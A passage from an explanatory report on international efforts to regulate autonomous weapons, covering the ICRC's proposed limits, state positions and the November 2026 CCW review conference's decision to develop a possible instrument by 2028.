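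The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes more specific demands in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also let other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target in the morning and full of civilians by the afternoon, and a machine may not detect the change. Under the ICRC's rules, the army couldn't have set its drones to attack buses, although the drones might still have mistaken one for a military vehicle.

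The American and Russian argument works fairly well for a strike that a commander orders, since existing law already makes it a crime. It works less well when nobody intended the strike and the army took reasonable care. Unlike rules that only restate current duties, a binding limit on the number of attacks would help there, because a state that exceeded it would be in breach regardless of intent, whether a commander or software launched the attacks.

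### The November conference

The supporters had a majority, though its size depends on the measure used. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further and approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

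The CCW's review conference met in Geneva the next month. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules, but some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reports. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Experts will develop an instrument over two years and make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said one was still possible.

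Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did for landmines and cluster bombs. Russia opposes moving the talks. South Africa does too, even though it wants a treaty, because it fears that separate forums would deepen the divisions. A treaty made elsewhere could contain the limits that the experts dropped, and no single country could veto it. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.
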